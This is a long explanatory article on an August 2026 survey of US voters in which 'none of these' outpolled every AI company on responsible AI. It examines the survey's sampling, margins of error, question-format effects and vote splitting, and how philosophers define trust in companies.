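# The August 2026 voter survey in which "none of these" beat every AI company on responsible AI

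## The survey, its makers and its sample

In August 2026, Veleonis and the US polling firm co/efficient released a survey of 1,566 registered US voters about artificial intelligence (AI). One question concerned responsible AI, a broad term for building and using AI safely, fairly and accountably that has no agreed definition. Respondents chose from a list of technology and AI companies, and more picked "none of these" than any single company. Their main concerns about AI were jobs, misinformation, and water and electricity costs.

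These facts do not include the exact wording of the question or the names of the companies. They also omit the share of respondents who chose each company or "none of these", so the size of the lead is unknown. It is unclear whether respondents could pick more than one company or say they were unsure. It is also unclear when and how co/efficient interviewed them, how it adjusted the sample afterwards, and who paid for the survey.

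A topline would settle most of these points. This is the published table of a poll's questions, exactly as worded, with the overall percentages, and it usually comes with a short note on method. AP-NORC (2026), a poll by a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, was conducted at about the same time and includes such a note. The partnership interviewed 1,036 adults between July 29 and August 10, 2026, 1,017 of them online and 19 by telephone. The note also lists the funder, USAFacts, the panel that supplied the respondents, and a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Readers can use these details to judge how far to rely on the poll's percentages.

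### The makers

co/efficient works largely for political campaigns, more than 700 of them by its own count. It interviews voters through live callers, online questionnaires, text messages that link to a web form, and automated calls in which a recording asks the questions. The clients on its website include the YMCA, Arcadia Solar and the politician Greg Steube. The firm also sells text messaging, phone outreach and digital advertising, and it offers to help clients "understand what people think and shape the narrative". Measuring opinion and trying to move it are thus parts of one business, which is common among campaign consultants. Outside elections, co/efficient offers public affairs research, "helping companies and nonprofits achieve their objectives".

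A memo from the 2020 election gives an idea of the usual product. In *Survey of KS Senate Race*, Munce (2020) told Keep Kansas Great PAC, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections), that the Republican Roger Marshall led Barbara Bollier by 51% to 39% in the race for a Kansas seat in the US Senate, and that Marshall had room to gain among Republican voters. Ryan Munce is now co/efficient's president. The client had a side in the contest, but that need not make the research less accurate, since a campaign wastes money if it relies on a wrong poll, and the election result shows whether a pollster's figures were far off. No official count will show what share of voters think that none of the AI companies is responsible, so readers' confidence in a survey on that question has to rest entirely on its method.

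The firm promises "radical transparency" and tells clients they will see its methodology and data. It has made much of both public for at least one recent poll. co/efficient's *Kansas Governor* (2026), a poll of the state's Republican primary dated July 28, 2026, prints the full question under each result and breaks the answers down by age, sex, education, ideology, region and past voting, among other traits. Publishing the August survey in the same detail would answer most of the open questions about it.

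The available facts don't show what Veleonis does, whether it paid for the survey or whether it helped write the questions. This matters because a company that sells AI, a company that sells protection against AI and a group that campaigns for regulation would each have a different interest in what voters think of the technology companies.

### Who the 1,566 people stand for

Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults, because non-citizens and citizens who have not enrolled to vote are left out. The group is still broader than likely voters, whom pollsters identify by asking about past voting or the intention to vote. The August survey covers registered voters and the AP-NORC poll covers adults, so their results could differ somewhat even if both pollsters had asked the same question on the same day.

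It is unknown how co/efficient identified registered voters for the August survey. Some pollsters ask respondents whether they are registered and take their word for it. Others draw their sample from a voter file, a list of registered voters compiled from state records, or check their respondents against one. Tang and Harty's *Views of AI and data centers* describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters that the firm Global Strategy Group ran in December 2025. The firm recruited people from an online panel and then verified them against a voter file.

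How respondents are recruited matters at least as much as how many there are. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so almost everyone has a known chance of selection. The AP-NORC poll used a panel that NORC recruits this way. Tang and Harty's respondents came from an opt-in panel, which consists of volunteers who have typically signed up to answer questionnaires for small rewards. Opt-in samples are cheap and fast, and they can give good results. But people who volunteer may differ from those who do not, and a larger sample does not remove that difference.

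The four methods that co/efficient offers include both probability and non-probability sampling. If the firm texted numbers drawn at random from a voter file, the August sample began as a probability sample, but most people ignore such texts, so the respondents would still be partly self-selected. If the firm surveyed people online, they could well have come from a volunteer panel. For co/efficient (2024), a Kansas poll of 1,006 likely voters about public financing to attract the Kansas City Chiefs football team, the firm combined text messages with landline calls. It may have done the same in August, but an older poll of a single state is weak evidence for that.

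No sample matches the population exactly, so pollsters weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others. If people under 35 make up 25% of registered voters but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them 2.5 times (25 divided by 10) and everyone else about 0.83 times (75 divided by 90). Young people then contribute a quarter of the result. In practice, pollsters weight on several traits at once. The 2024 Kansas poll used age, gender, education, registered party and television market.

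Weighting makes the sample match the population on the chosen traits, but it improves other answers only to the extent that they correlate with those traits. People who distrust technology may be less willing to tap a link in a text message from a stranger, whatever their age or party. If so, a survey by text would include too few of them in every age group, and weighting by age could not correct this. The error could also run the other way, if people who are angry about AI are more likely to finish a questionnaire about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline covering 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July 2026, breaks down its answers by how much respondents use AI. A similar breakdown of the August survey would show whether heavy users and non-users answered differently and how many of each the sample contained.

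### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a poll percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled, usually at 95% confidence. This means that if a pollster repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure.

For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's figure and the true one) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. This margin is largest when p is one half, where it equals 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.98, divided by the square root of n. The August survey had 1,566 respondents, so its largest margin is about 2.5 percentage points. Shares further from one half have slightly smaller margins, such as about 2 points for a company with 20% of the answers.

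That figure assumes that every respondent counts equally, which isn't true in a weighted survey. When a few people count for much more than the rest, the result depends heavily on who those few happen to be, so it is less precise. The design effect is the number by which weighting, together with any other departure from simple random sampling, multiplies the variance of an estimate. A common approximation divides the average squared weight by the square of the average weight. In the example of the under-35s, 10% of respondents have a weight of 2.5 and 90% have a weight of 0.83. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 1.25, so the design effect is 1.25. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. A survey of 1,566 people weighted in this way would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,253.

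Real surveys weight on more traits and often lose more precision as a result. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the topline for a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026, reports a design effect of 1.68. The center used a probability-based panel, weighted on age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and other traits, and calculated the design effect by repeating its estimates with many alternative sets of weights. If the August survey had the same design effect, its effective sample would be about 932 people and its margin of error about 3.2 points.

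The value of 1.68 is borrowed, and the true one for the August survey could be higher or lower. Other polls give an idea of the range. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a poll of 1,004 likely voters for a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its margin of error was 4.7 points, while the simple formula gives 3.1. The poll was weighted by 2024 vote and whether respondents had passed attention checks, as well as by the usual traits. Napolitan News Service (2025) polled 1,000 registered voters online with quotas and light weighting, and published the margin from the simple formula. The design effects in the table below are calculated by comparing each published margin with the simple one, assuming the pollster used the standard 95% formula.

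| Poll | Sample | Simple margin | Published margin | Implied design effect | August survey's margin at that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| AP-NORC | 1,036 adults | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Napolitan News Service | 1,000 registered voters | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| co/efficient, Kansas 2024 | 1,006 likely voters | 3.09 | 3.09 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

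The last row covers co/efficient, the firm behind the August survey. In 2024 it weighted its Kansas sample on five traits but published the margin of error for an unweighted sample. A design effect of 1 would require weights that barely vary, which is unlikely with five traits. Many pollsters report the simpler figure, and doing so is not a sign of bad faith. But if co/efficient did the same in August, a margin of 2.5 points would probably be too narrow by half a point or more.

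The published margin of error applies to a single percentage, not to a lead, which is the difference between two percentages that are both subject to chance. For shares p and q in the same single-choice question (one that allows one answer from a list), the margin on the difference is 1.96 times the square root of (p + q − (p − q)²)/n. For example, the Cicero Institute's *2025 National AI Poll* (2025), from a US policy institute, asked voters whom they trust most to develop advances in AI, and 23% chose technology corporations while 17% chose "none of them". In a sample of 1,566, the margin on that six-point gap would be about 3.1 points, or about 4 points with Annenberg's design effect. The gap exceeds both margins, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a three-point gap could be. Until the August percentages are available, it is not possible to tell whether the lead of "none of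 these" exceeds its margin.

Subgroups have wider margins again. A crosstab is a table that breaks a poll's answers down by group, such as party or age. The Cicero Institute's question shows what one can add:

| Most trusted to develop AI | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists and researchers | 30% | 36% | 49% | 38% |
| Technology corporations | 32% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
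| None of them | 17% | 23% | 13% | 17% |
| Government | 7% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Unsure or no opinion | 15% | 20% | 12% | 16% |

A topline would report only the right-hand column, where scientists are well ahead of corporations. In the column for Republicans the two are almost level, but each party's column rests on only part of the sample. In a subgroup of 500 people the simple margin of error is about 4.4 points, or about 5.7 with a design effect of 1.68. The two-point difference among Republicans could easily be noise, and crosstabs from the August survey would call for the same caution.

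All of these margins account only for chance in the selection of respondents. They do not cover errors from people the pollster could not reach, people who refused, careless answers, or the wording and order of the questions. The formula also assumes random selection, so a pollster who applies it to an opt-in panel is assuming that weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample, which may not be true. The total error of a poll is therefore usually larger than the published margin, and no formula can calculate the difference.

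### How a sponsor can shape a result

Wording effects are the easiest of these other errors to see, provided that the pollster publishes the wording. In co/efficient's Kansas primary poll, the firm first asked respondents whom they would vote for, and 34% chose Ty Masterson while 22% were undecided. Later in the questionnaire, it told them that President Trump had endorsed Masterson and asked again. Masterson's share rose to 40% and the undecided share fell to 17%, even though 77% of respondents already believed that Trump had endorsed him. In the first week of the same series, when fewer people knew of the endorsement, the added sentence raised Masterson's share from 28% to 41%. The firm openly labels the exercise message testing. Still, the effect of the added sentence was more than twice the simple margin of error of the August survey, and a reader who saw only the second question's percentage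 could not detect it.

A similar effect appears in polling on the data centers that run AI systems. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* presented an argument for building more of them, to boost the economy and compete with China, and tested two replies. The first accepted more building provided that it protected consumers and the environment and that technology companies paid their fair share, and it beat the original argument by 44 points. The second called for slowing or stopping construction, and its margin was 40 points smaller. A sponsor could truthfully report either that voters overwhelmingly side with critics of the industry or that they are nearly evenly split, depending on which reply the questionnaire included.

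Sponsors also choose the topic. In December 2025 two organisations with different aims each sponsored a poll of 1,800 registered voters. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), which promotes US industry, reported that 73% want data center projects to maximise job growth by using American-made materials. The summary links the group's cause to a goal that few people oppose, and it mentions no extra cost. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies, asked in its *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) how far voters trust "the Trump Administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public", and 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all". Naming the administration rather than "the federal government" invites respondents to answer partly as supporters or opponents of the president. Another question listed "Big Tech", a label more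 common among the industry's critics than within it, as an answer alongside "workers" and "ordinary consumers and families".

Each poll probably gives a fair estimate of how registered voters would answer its questions. But the manufacturing group had no need to ask about trust in regulators, nor the technology critics about the origin of steel, so a reader's idea of what concerns voters about AI would depend on which poll they saw. The August survey's list of concerns could have the same effect. If co/efficient offered jobs, misinformation, water and electricity as ready-made answers, respondents could choose only among the worries that the questionnaire's writers had thought of.

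Some surveys use more neutral designs. Napolitan News Service asked whether AI gives more power to the companies that create it or to the individuals who use it, so respondents heard both possibilities, and 59% chose the companies. In the same poll, it also asked whether AI poses a serious threat to national security, which is slightly more leading because it names no alternative. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) went further and gave respondents background information and arguments for and against each policy, in a survey of about 20 minutes. This reduces the influence of a single loaded phrase, but people who have just read a briefing no longer represent a public that has not, so the results describe what voters might think after some study.

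The last means of influence is selective release. A client who pays for twenty questions may publish only the five with the most welcome answers, even if each of those five is sound. Full toplines make this harder to hide. The Tech Oversight Project's document, for example, numbers its questions, so a missing number would at least raise suspicion. A press release with a few percentages doesn't allow that check. Even when nothing is omitted, the short label a pollster puts on a chart can differ from what respondents heard. In the Kansas poll, the summary's "Taxes/Spending" was "cutting taxes and wasteful government spending" in the questionnaire, and some of the 21% who chose it may have been responding to the word "wasteful". "Responsible AI" could be a similar label. The voters in August may have been asked which company they trust, which is doing the most for safety, or which they associate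 with the phrase, and "none of these" would mean something different in each case.

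## What a lead for "none of these" shows

The August result invites a short argument:

1. "None of these" drew a larger share of the answers than any company did.
2. A voter who chooses "none of these" distrusts every company on the list.
3. Therefore, voters trust no AI company.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. "None of these" had the largest share, but that share may be well under half, and the argument leaves out everyone who named a company.

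"None of these" can lead with a smaller share when the survey lists more companies. With eight companies and no other answers, it could lead with just over 11% (100 divided by 9) if the companies split the rest evenly. With twelve companies, it could lead with just under 8%. Real answers do not split so evenly, and the share in August was probably much higher, but if a report gives only the order of the answers, readers can be sure only that the share was above this minimum.

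### An invented example of vote splitting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 voters are asked which company is the most responsible on AI and can choose one of eight companies, A to H, or "none of these", which is listed last. Thirty-four voters pick "none of these" and 66 pick a company. Companies A to H get 15, 13, 11, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 2 votes.

"None of these" came first with more than twice the share of company A, and in a sample of 1,566 people a 19-point lead would be far too large to be due to chance. But two thirds of the voters named a company. Their answers were split among eight options, while everyone who rejected the whole list chose the same one. The same problem occurs in elections when several similar candidates split their supporters' votes and a rival comes first with a minority of the vote.

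The pollster's choice of answers therefore affects which one leads. If a single answer covered companies A, B and C, and their supporters stayed with it, that answer would have 39 votes and "none of these" would come second. Adding more companies tends to help "none of these", because the new companies take votes mainly from the others. But a few people who would otherwise have chosen "none of these" may pick an added company, so the effect is not certain.

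Suppose the same 100 voters, with the same opinions, answer in two other formats. In a select-all question, they can choose any number of answers from the list. In separate ratings, they call each company responsible or not responsible, or say they don't know.

| Answer | Single choice | Select all | Separate ratings: "responsible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 34 | 34 | not an option |
| Company A | 15 | 28 | 34 |
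| Company B | 13 | 40 | 48 |
| Company C | 11 | 36 | 45 |
| Company D | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Company E | 7 | 15 | 24 |
| Company F | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Company G | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Company H | 2 | 6 | 10 |

In the select-all version, the voters hold the same opinions. The 34 who reject the list still tick "none of these", and the other 66 tick an average of two and a half companies each. Companies B and C overtake "none of these", which drops to third place. Company A had the most first choices of any company, but few other voters tick it, so it falls from first to third among the companies.

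Separate ratings have no "none of these" box, so the pollster has to count the people who called no company responsible. Suppose there are 22. Then 12 of the 34 who chose "none of these" from the list called at least one company responsible when rating each separately. Company B does best, with 48 people calling it responsible. One sponsor could truthfully report that no AI company has the confidence of a majority, and another that 78% of voters consider at least one responsible.

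Ratings could also come out worse for the companies than the single-choice question did. Someone asked for the most responsible company can name the least bad one without trusting it. If half of the 66 voters who named a company did that, only 33 would have named one they considered responsible. The number who trust a company could be higher or lower than 66.

In both list formats, the share of respondents who named at least one company is 100 minus the shares for "none of these" and "don't know", with skipped questions counted as "don't know". This requires only that nobody can tick both "none of these" and a company. In the example, the calculation gives 66 for both the single-choice and select-all versions. Adding up the companies' shares also gives 66 for single choice, but it gives 165 for select-all because most people ticked several. For the August survey, the "none of these" and "don't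 know" percentages would be enough to work out how many voters named a company. If "none of these" had 34% and "don't know" had 20%, only 46% would have named one.

### What changing the format does in real surveys

*When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) describes a Pew Research Center experiment that compared lists with item-by-item questions among 4,581 US adults. Half of them ticked items on a list of misfortunes, such as losing a job, and half answered yes or no to each item. The yes-or-no group reported more of every misfortune, by 8 percentage points on average. The largest difference was for being overcharged by a dishonest mechanic or home repairman, which 52% of the yes-or-no group reported, against 36% of the list group. The researchers judged the higher figures more accurate because few people would report misfortunes they hadn't had.

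The order of the items hardly changed in that experiment, which counts against the reshuffling in the invented example. But the order did change in an earlier Pew test, which asked 4,867 adults in 2017 which personal traits described them well. "Honor and duty are my core values" came second with 78% in the item-by-item format and fourth with 44% in the list. Lau and Kennedy suggest that format affects answers about vague attitudes more than answers about concrete events. An opinion on whether a company is responsible about AI is much closer to a personal value than to a repair bill, so the 2017 test is probably the better guide to the August question.

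The order of a list also affects which items people choose. In the list of traits, respondents were about 14 points more likely to tick whichever trait came first than whichever came last, while the item-by-item version had no such effect. Pollsters usually shuffle the items for each respondent to even this out, but "none of these" normally stays at the bottom. On a screen, that position would, if anything, reduce its share. Over the telephone, it could increase it, since people best remember the option they heard last. The direction of the bias in the August survey therefore depends on how co/efficient interviewed its respondents.

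*Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons of the two formats among students at Washington State University. On average, students marked 4.1 options per question on a list and 5.0 when they had to answer for each option. One of the largest gaps was on an opinion question, where students ticked 4.4 of 12 descriptions of the campus on a list and endorsed 6.6 one by one. They took about two and a half times as long over the item-by-item questions, and those who rushed through a list tended to favour the options near the top. Smyth and colleagues note that an empty box on a list can mean that the option does not apply, or that the respondent is undecided or overlooked it. If the August question was a select-all list, a company's low share would therefore not show how many people distrust it.

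MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports that the effect ranges from almost zero, in one of the research firm's own surveys, to 24 points, in a 2015 study. So it would be wrong to use a figure from any of these experiments to correct the August result.

### How large a lead has to be

The argument's other starting point is that "none of these" really was ahead among registered voters, and not just among the 1,566 in the sample. This depends on the margin of error for a lead, as set out earlier. With p1 and p2 as the two shares, the formula is:

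1.96 × √((p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)²)/n)

Le, Diop and Al-Emadi (2013), in *Practical Guidance on Calculating Sampling Error in Election Polls*, derive the formula by scoring each respondent 1 for choosing the leading answer, −1 for choosing the runner-up, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, p1 − p2. The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Both 1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average of the squares is p1 + p2, and the variance is p1 + p2 − (p1 − p2)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

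If "none of these" had 30% and the top company 20%, the shares would sum to 0.50 and the square of the gap would be 0.01. The margin of error on the lead would then be 1.96 × √((0.50 − 0.01) / 1,566), or about 3.5 points. With the design effect of 1.68 borrowed earlier from the Annenberg topline, it would be about 4.5 points. The 10-point lead would exceed either margin.

The margin of error that pollsters usually publish is a poor substitute for this calculation, because the margin for a gap normally lies somewhere between one and two times the published figure. Le and colleagues give the example of a December 2011 Gallup poll of Republican voters that had Newt Gingrich at 29% and Mitt Romney at 24%, with a margin of error of 4 points. It would be wrong to call the 5-point lead real because it is more than 4, or a tie because it is less than 8. A published margin of 4 points corresponds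 to a simple random sample of about 600 people, for which the formula gives a margin of 5.8 points for the gap. Gingrich's lead was smaller than that, so it could have been chance.

For a weighted sample, Le and colleagues recommend calculating the variance of the scores with statistical software, which requires the individual answers and their weights. In a select-all question, the formula would fail for comparing two companies, because one person can tick both, but it would still work for comparing "none of these" with a company, since nobody can choose both.

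### Why a voter might choose "none of these"

The premise that "none of these" expresses distrust of every company is the hardest to test, because people can choose it for other reasons. Some may not know enough of the companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. Some know the names but have never thought about which company acts responsibly. Others may prefer an organisation that is not on the list, such as a university, or may reject the question because they think lawmakers are responsible for AI or that "responsible AI" is an empty phrase. Some are in a hurry and choose whatever lets them move on.

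The "don't know" option matters here because people without an opinion can choose it instead of "none of these." Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan the researchers filed in advance) with 4,810 US adults from an online panel. Everyone got eight questions asking whether they supported or opposed a policy. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, also had a "don't know" option, and both groups could skip any question. Respondents without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 15% of the time.

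The difference was largest on taxes. When the estate tax question offered only two answers, a majority wanted to abolish the tax. When "don't know" was available, it was the most common answer, at 38.5%. One participant who answered "don't know" and then had to give an opinion wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid". More than 20% of the least informed respondents chose "don't know", compared with about 10% of the best informed. Offering the option also made people more confident in the opinions they did give, especially on the estate tax.

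If the August questionnaire had no "don't know" option, voters without an opinion would rarely have skipped the question, and "none of these" may have been the most accurate answer available to them. Suppose 15 of the 100 voters in the invented example had no opinion and all chose "none of these". Only 19 of the 34 would then have rejected the companies, and without the other 15, the lead over company A would shrink from 19 points to 4. This is an extreme case, since some of those voters would have guessed a company instead. Elkjær and Wlezien's questions had no "none of these" option, so their experiment doesn't show how people without an opinion divide between guessing and choosing "none of these".

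*The Impact of “No Opinion” Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) makes an older argument against offering "don't know" at all. It analysed nine experiments from three household surveys and concluded that the option encourages satisficing, which means giving a merely good-enough answer to save effort. On this view, many people who say "don't know" have an opinion and would report it if pressed. Elkjær and Wlezien accept that this happens on familiar issues, but find that on obscure ones the option mostly attracts people who really do not know. If voters also use "none of these" to save effort, some of those who chose it could have named a company with a little more thought.

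Hurried respondents do not always choose "none of these", however. In Pew's experiment on misfortunes, only 1% of the people who saw a list ticked it. That list covered events in people's own lives, which are much easier to answer questions about than the conduct of AI companies, but the result still makes it less likely that haste alone would put "none of these" in first place.

Pressure to answer can also inflate the companies' shares. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, asked people about three made-up public issues, and a substantial number gave an opinion. They attributed this largely to how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" answers. Some of the voters who named a company in August may also have picked a familiar name to get past the question. The errors therefore run in both directions, and the topline figures are not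 enough to separate them. *Public Opinion Without Opinions?*, a Leiden University study of survey non-answers, describes the reasons for "don't know" answers as very difficult to analyse empirically and does not try to sort the answers by motive. A follow-up question asking people why they chose "none of these" would help, but would make the survey longer and more expensive.

### A list of developers instead of companies

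The Cicero Institute's February 2025 poll is a useful comparison because it treated the industry as a single option. It offered 1,170 likely voters a choice between the government, technology corporations, and credentialed scientists and researchers. Of those voters, 17% chose "none of them," 16% were unsure, and 67% chose one of the three kinds of developer.

Corporations, with 23%, came ahead of "none of them", but that order depends on grouping the companies together. If the poll had listed eight companies separately and the 23% had split among them in the same proportions as in the invented example, the most popular company would have had about 5%. With no change in voters' opinions, "none of them" would then have beaten every technology company by at least 12 points, a result much like the one from August.

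A list that contains only companies can also raise the share of voters who choose "none of them". In the Cicero poll, 44% of voters chose scientists or the government. Without those options, they would have had to name a company, say they were unsure or choose "none of them". If a third of them had chosen "none of them", its share would have risen from 17% to about 32%, even though the added voters trusted scientists or the government to develop AI.

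Among independents, however, "none of them" led corporations by six points, though the poll included only about 390 independents, so that lead could be chance. The poll also took place a year and a half before the August survey, and it asked about developing AI, which is not quite the same as being responsible with it.

Many people seem to have no opinion on AI. In the same poll, 37% of respondents were unsure or had no opinion about an independent council to advise elected leaders on AI laws, and 32% were unsure or had no opinion about whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Judging the conduct of individual companies requires at least as much knowledge. If the August survey did not record such answers separately, its "none of these" share probably includes many of them.

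### The case for reading the answer as distrust

Still, distrust is probably the main reason so many voters chose "none of these". Respondents with even a mild preference for one company could easily have named it. Unfamiliarity is also a weak explanation if the list included the largest technology companies. In a Caltech survey, at least 92% of registered voters had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Only 1.8% claimed to know a company the researchers had invented, so few respondents were pretending to recognize names.

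Americans also express a great deal of distrust when asked directly. According to Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly*, 83% of Americans do not trust those companies to develop AI responsibly and 15% do. Distrust was similar among Republicans (86%), Democrats (81%) and independents (83%). The question covers a topic close to that of the August survey, but it doesn't divide answers among a list of companies. On Gallup's trust question about AI, the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

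Two writers on the November 2026 US midterm elections reached similar conclusions. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported a survey in which distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), an opinion article in TIME, argued that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest.

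If the Ipsos figure is roughly right for registered voters, the August result may understate distrust, because it is very unlikely that 83% of respondents chose "none of these". Many voters who distrust the industry would then have named a company anyway, perhaps because they thought it the least bad. In that case, vote splitting exaggerates the lead of "none of these" over each company, but more voters named a company than trust the industry.

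The Ipsos result is good evidence that most Americans distrust AI companies as a group. It is weaker evidence that voters trust no AI company, because the question did not ask about companies one at a time. A person can distrust an industry and still trust one firm in it, as people often do with banks or airlines. Only separate ratings of each company, with a "don't know" option, would show how many voters do this with AI companies.

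## What it means to trust a company on responsible AI

Even separate ratings of each company would not show what voters understood by the question. To trust someone is to rely on them for something while being open to harm if they fail. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. A person who pastes a medical letter into a chatbot and cannot see what happens to it trusts the company in this sense. Someone who types in a crossword clue risks almost nothing, so they need hardly any trust.

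People usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says the sensible reply to "Do you trust fishmongers?" is "To do what?" She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus, and she thinks polls are very bad guides to trust because they ignore such distinctions. The August question partly meets this objection because it named a task, but "responsible AI" is broad, and a voter could easily trust a company with one part of it and not another.

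### Grounds for trust

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge whether to trust someone: ability, benevolence, and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant area, which does not carry over from one task to the next. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The model describes two parties who work together, so it fits voters and companies somewhat less well, but it still helps show how two voters can distrust the same company for unrelated reasons. One may doubt that its engineers can control what they build, while the other may trust their skill but expect the company to drop its safety rules when a rival gets ahead.

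In a June 2026 Verasight survey, only 9% of American adults thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought they were meant to do both equally, and 33% were unsure.

Philosophers disagree about how much goodwill should matter. O'Neill's test is whether someone is competent, honest and reliable, and it leaves goodwill out. Annette Baier held that trust involves relying on another's goodwill, but critics reply that people often trust strangers without assuming any. Russell Hardin argued that self-interest can be enough, if the trusted party wants the relationship to continue and so takes the other's interests into account. On that view, a subscriber could trust an AI company that wants to keep subscribers. The argument is weaker for most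 people in a voter survey, because someone who fears losing a job to AI or being fooled by a fake video may not be a subscriber.

Trust also differs from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it breaks, but only someone they trusted can betray them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley held that trust, unlike reliance, requires a commitment by the trusted party. AI companies have made such commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert rating of nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to specified danger limits. On Hawley's account, a voter who counted on such a pledge could feel betrayed.

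Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If it doesn't, a voter who says they trust a company may mean only that it will probably behave acceptably.

Trust is an attitude people have towards a company, and it can be higher or lower than the company's trustworthiness warrants. O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. People might also trust a careful company too little because it publishes little about its work. O'Neill therefore rejects the aim of raising trust in general, and would rather people trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest. By that standard, a large share for "none of these" in the August survey would be good news only if the companies deserved it, which the survey can't establish because it measured only attitudes.

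Companies can give people evidence to judge by. O'Neill trusts a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, because the shop has made itself vulnerable to its customers. An AI company could likewise let outsiders test its models and publish the results, even embarrassing ones.

### Favourability, reputation and use

Favourability is a good or bad opinion of a company, and people can trust a product for a task without thinking well of the industry behind it. In Verasight's June survey, 45% of adults agreed that they trust AI tools to give them accurate information, but only 27% thought that AI companies do more good than harm. Even if all of that 27% also trusted the tools, at least 18% of adults would trust the tools' accuracy without thinking that the companies do more good than harm.

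Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,087 adults answered open questions aloud in March and April. The survey quoted Elon Musk, who owns the company that makes the chatbot Grok, on the dangers of AI. The warnings convinced many respondents, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Opinions of Grok depended less on the product than on what people already thought of Musk.

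A company's reputation is what people generally believe about it. It is often the first evidence anyone has about whether to trust the company, and Mayer and colleagues expect people to judge a new partner's integrity partly from what third parties report. But a company may have earned its reputation on a different task from the one it is now being trusted with. A parent may know that a tutoring app has excellent reviews and still not leave a child alone with it, because the reviewers judged the maths lessons, not what the company does with recordings of children's voices.

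Willingness to use a product is the weakest sign of trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate without trust when little is at stake, when someone else will punish bad behaviour, or when they have no alternative. For example, an employee whose firm has built AI into its email can use it without trusting the company that made it. Verasight's figures imply that about 69% of adults had used an AI tool in the previous 30 days, while 55% did not trust such tools to be accurate. Because those shares total 124%, at least 24% of adults must have used AI tools without trusting their accuracy. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how a company would do in a survey like the August one.

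### Which companies voters know

Voters can hardly judge a company they have never heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) gives the full results of the Caltech survey of 2,187 registered voters in March 2026. Almost everyone had heard of the large technology companies, with Google and Amazon highest at 96%. Far fewer had heard of the companies that mainly work on AI or supply its chips: 74% for OpenAI, 54% for NVIDIA, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for DeepSeek and 15% for xAI.

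When voters can pick only one company as the most responsible, the ranking partly measures how well known each company is. If nobody picks a company they don't know, each company's share of the vote is the share of voters who know it multiplied by its share among those voters. Suppose a quarter of the voters who know Google pick Google, and a quarter of those who know Anthropic pick Anthropic. Google would get 24% of all voters (0.96 × 0.25) and Anthropic about 12% (0.47 × 0.25). Anthropic would need 51% of the voters who know it to match Google.

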